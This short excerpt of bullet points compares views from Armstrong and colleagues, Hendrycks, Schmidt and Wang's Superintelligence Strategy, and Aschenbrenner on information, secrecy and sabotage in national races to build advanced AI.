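- Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about one another's progress. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to know more, so that nobody attacks by mistake or misses the moment when a rival is about to win.
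- Aschenbrenner expected the United States to be able to keep and use a lead if it protected its secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rivals to sabotage the project before the lead becomes decisive.
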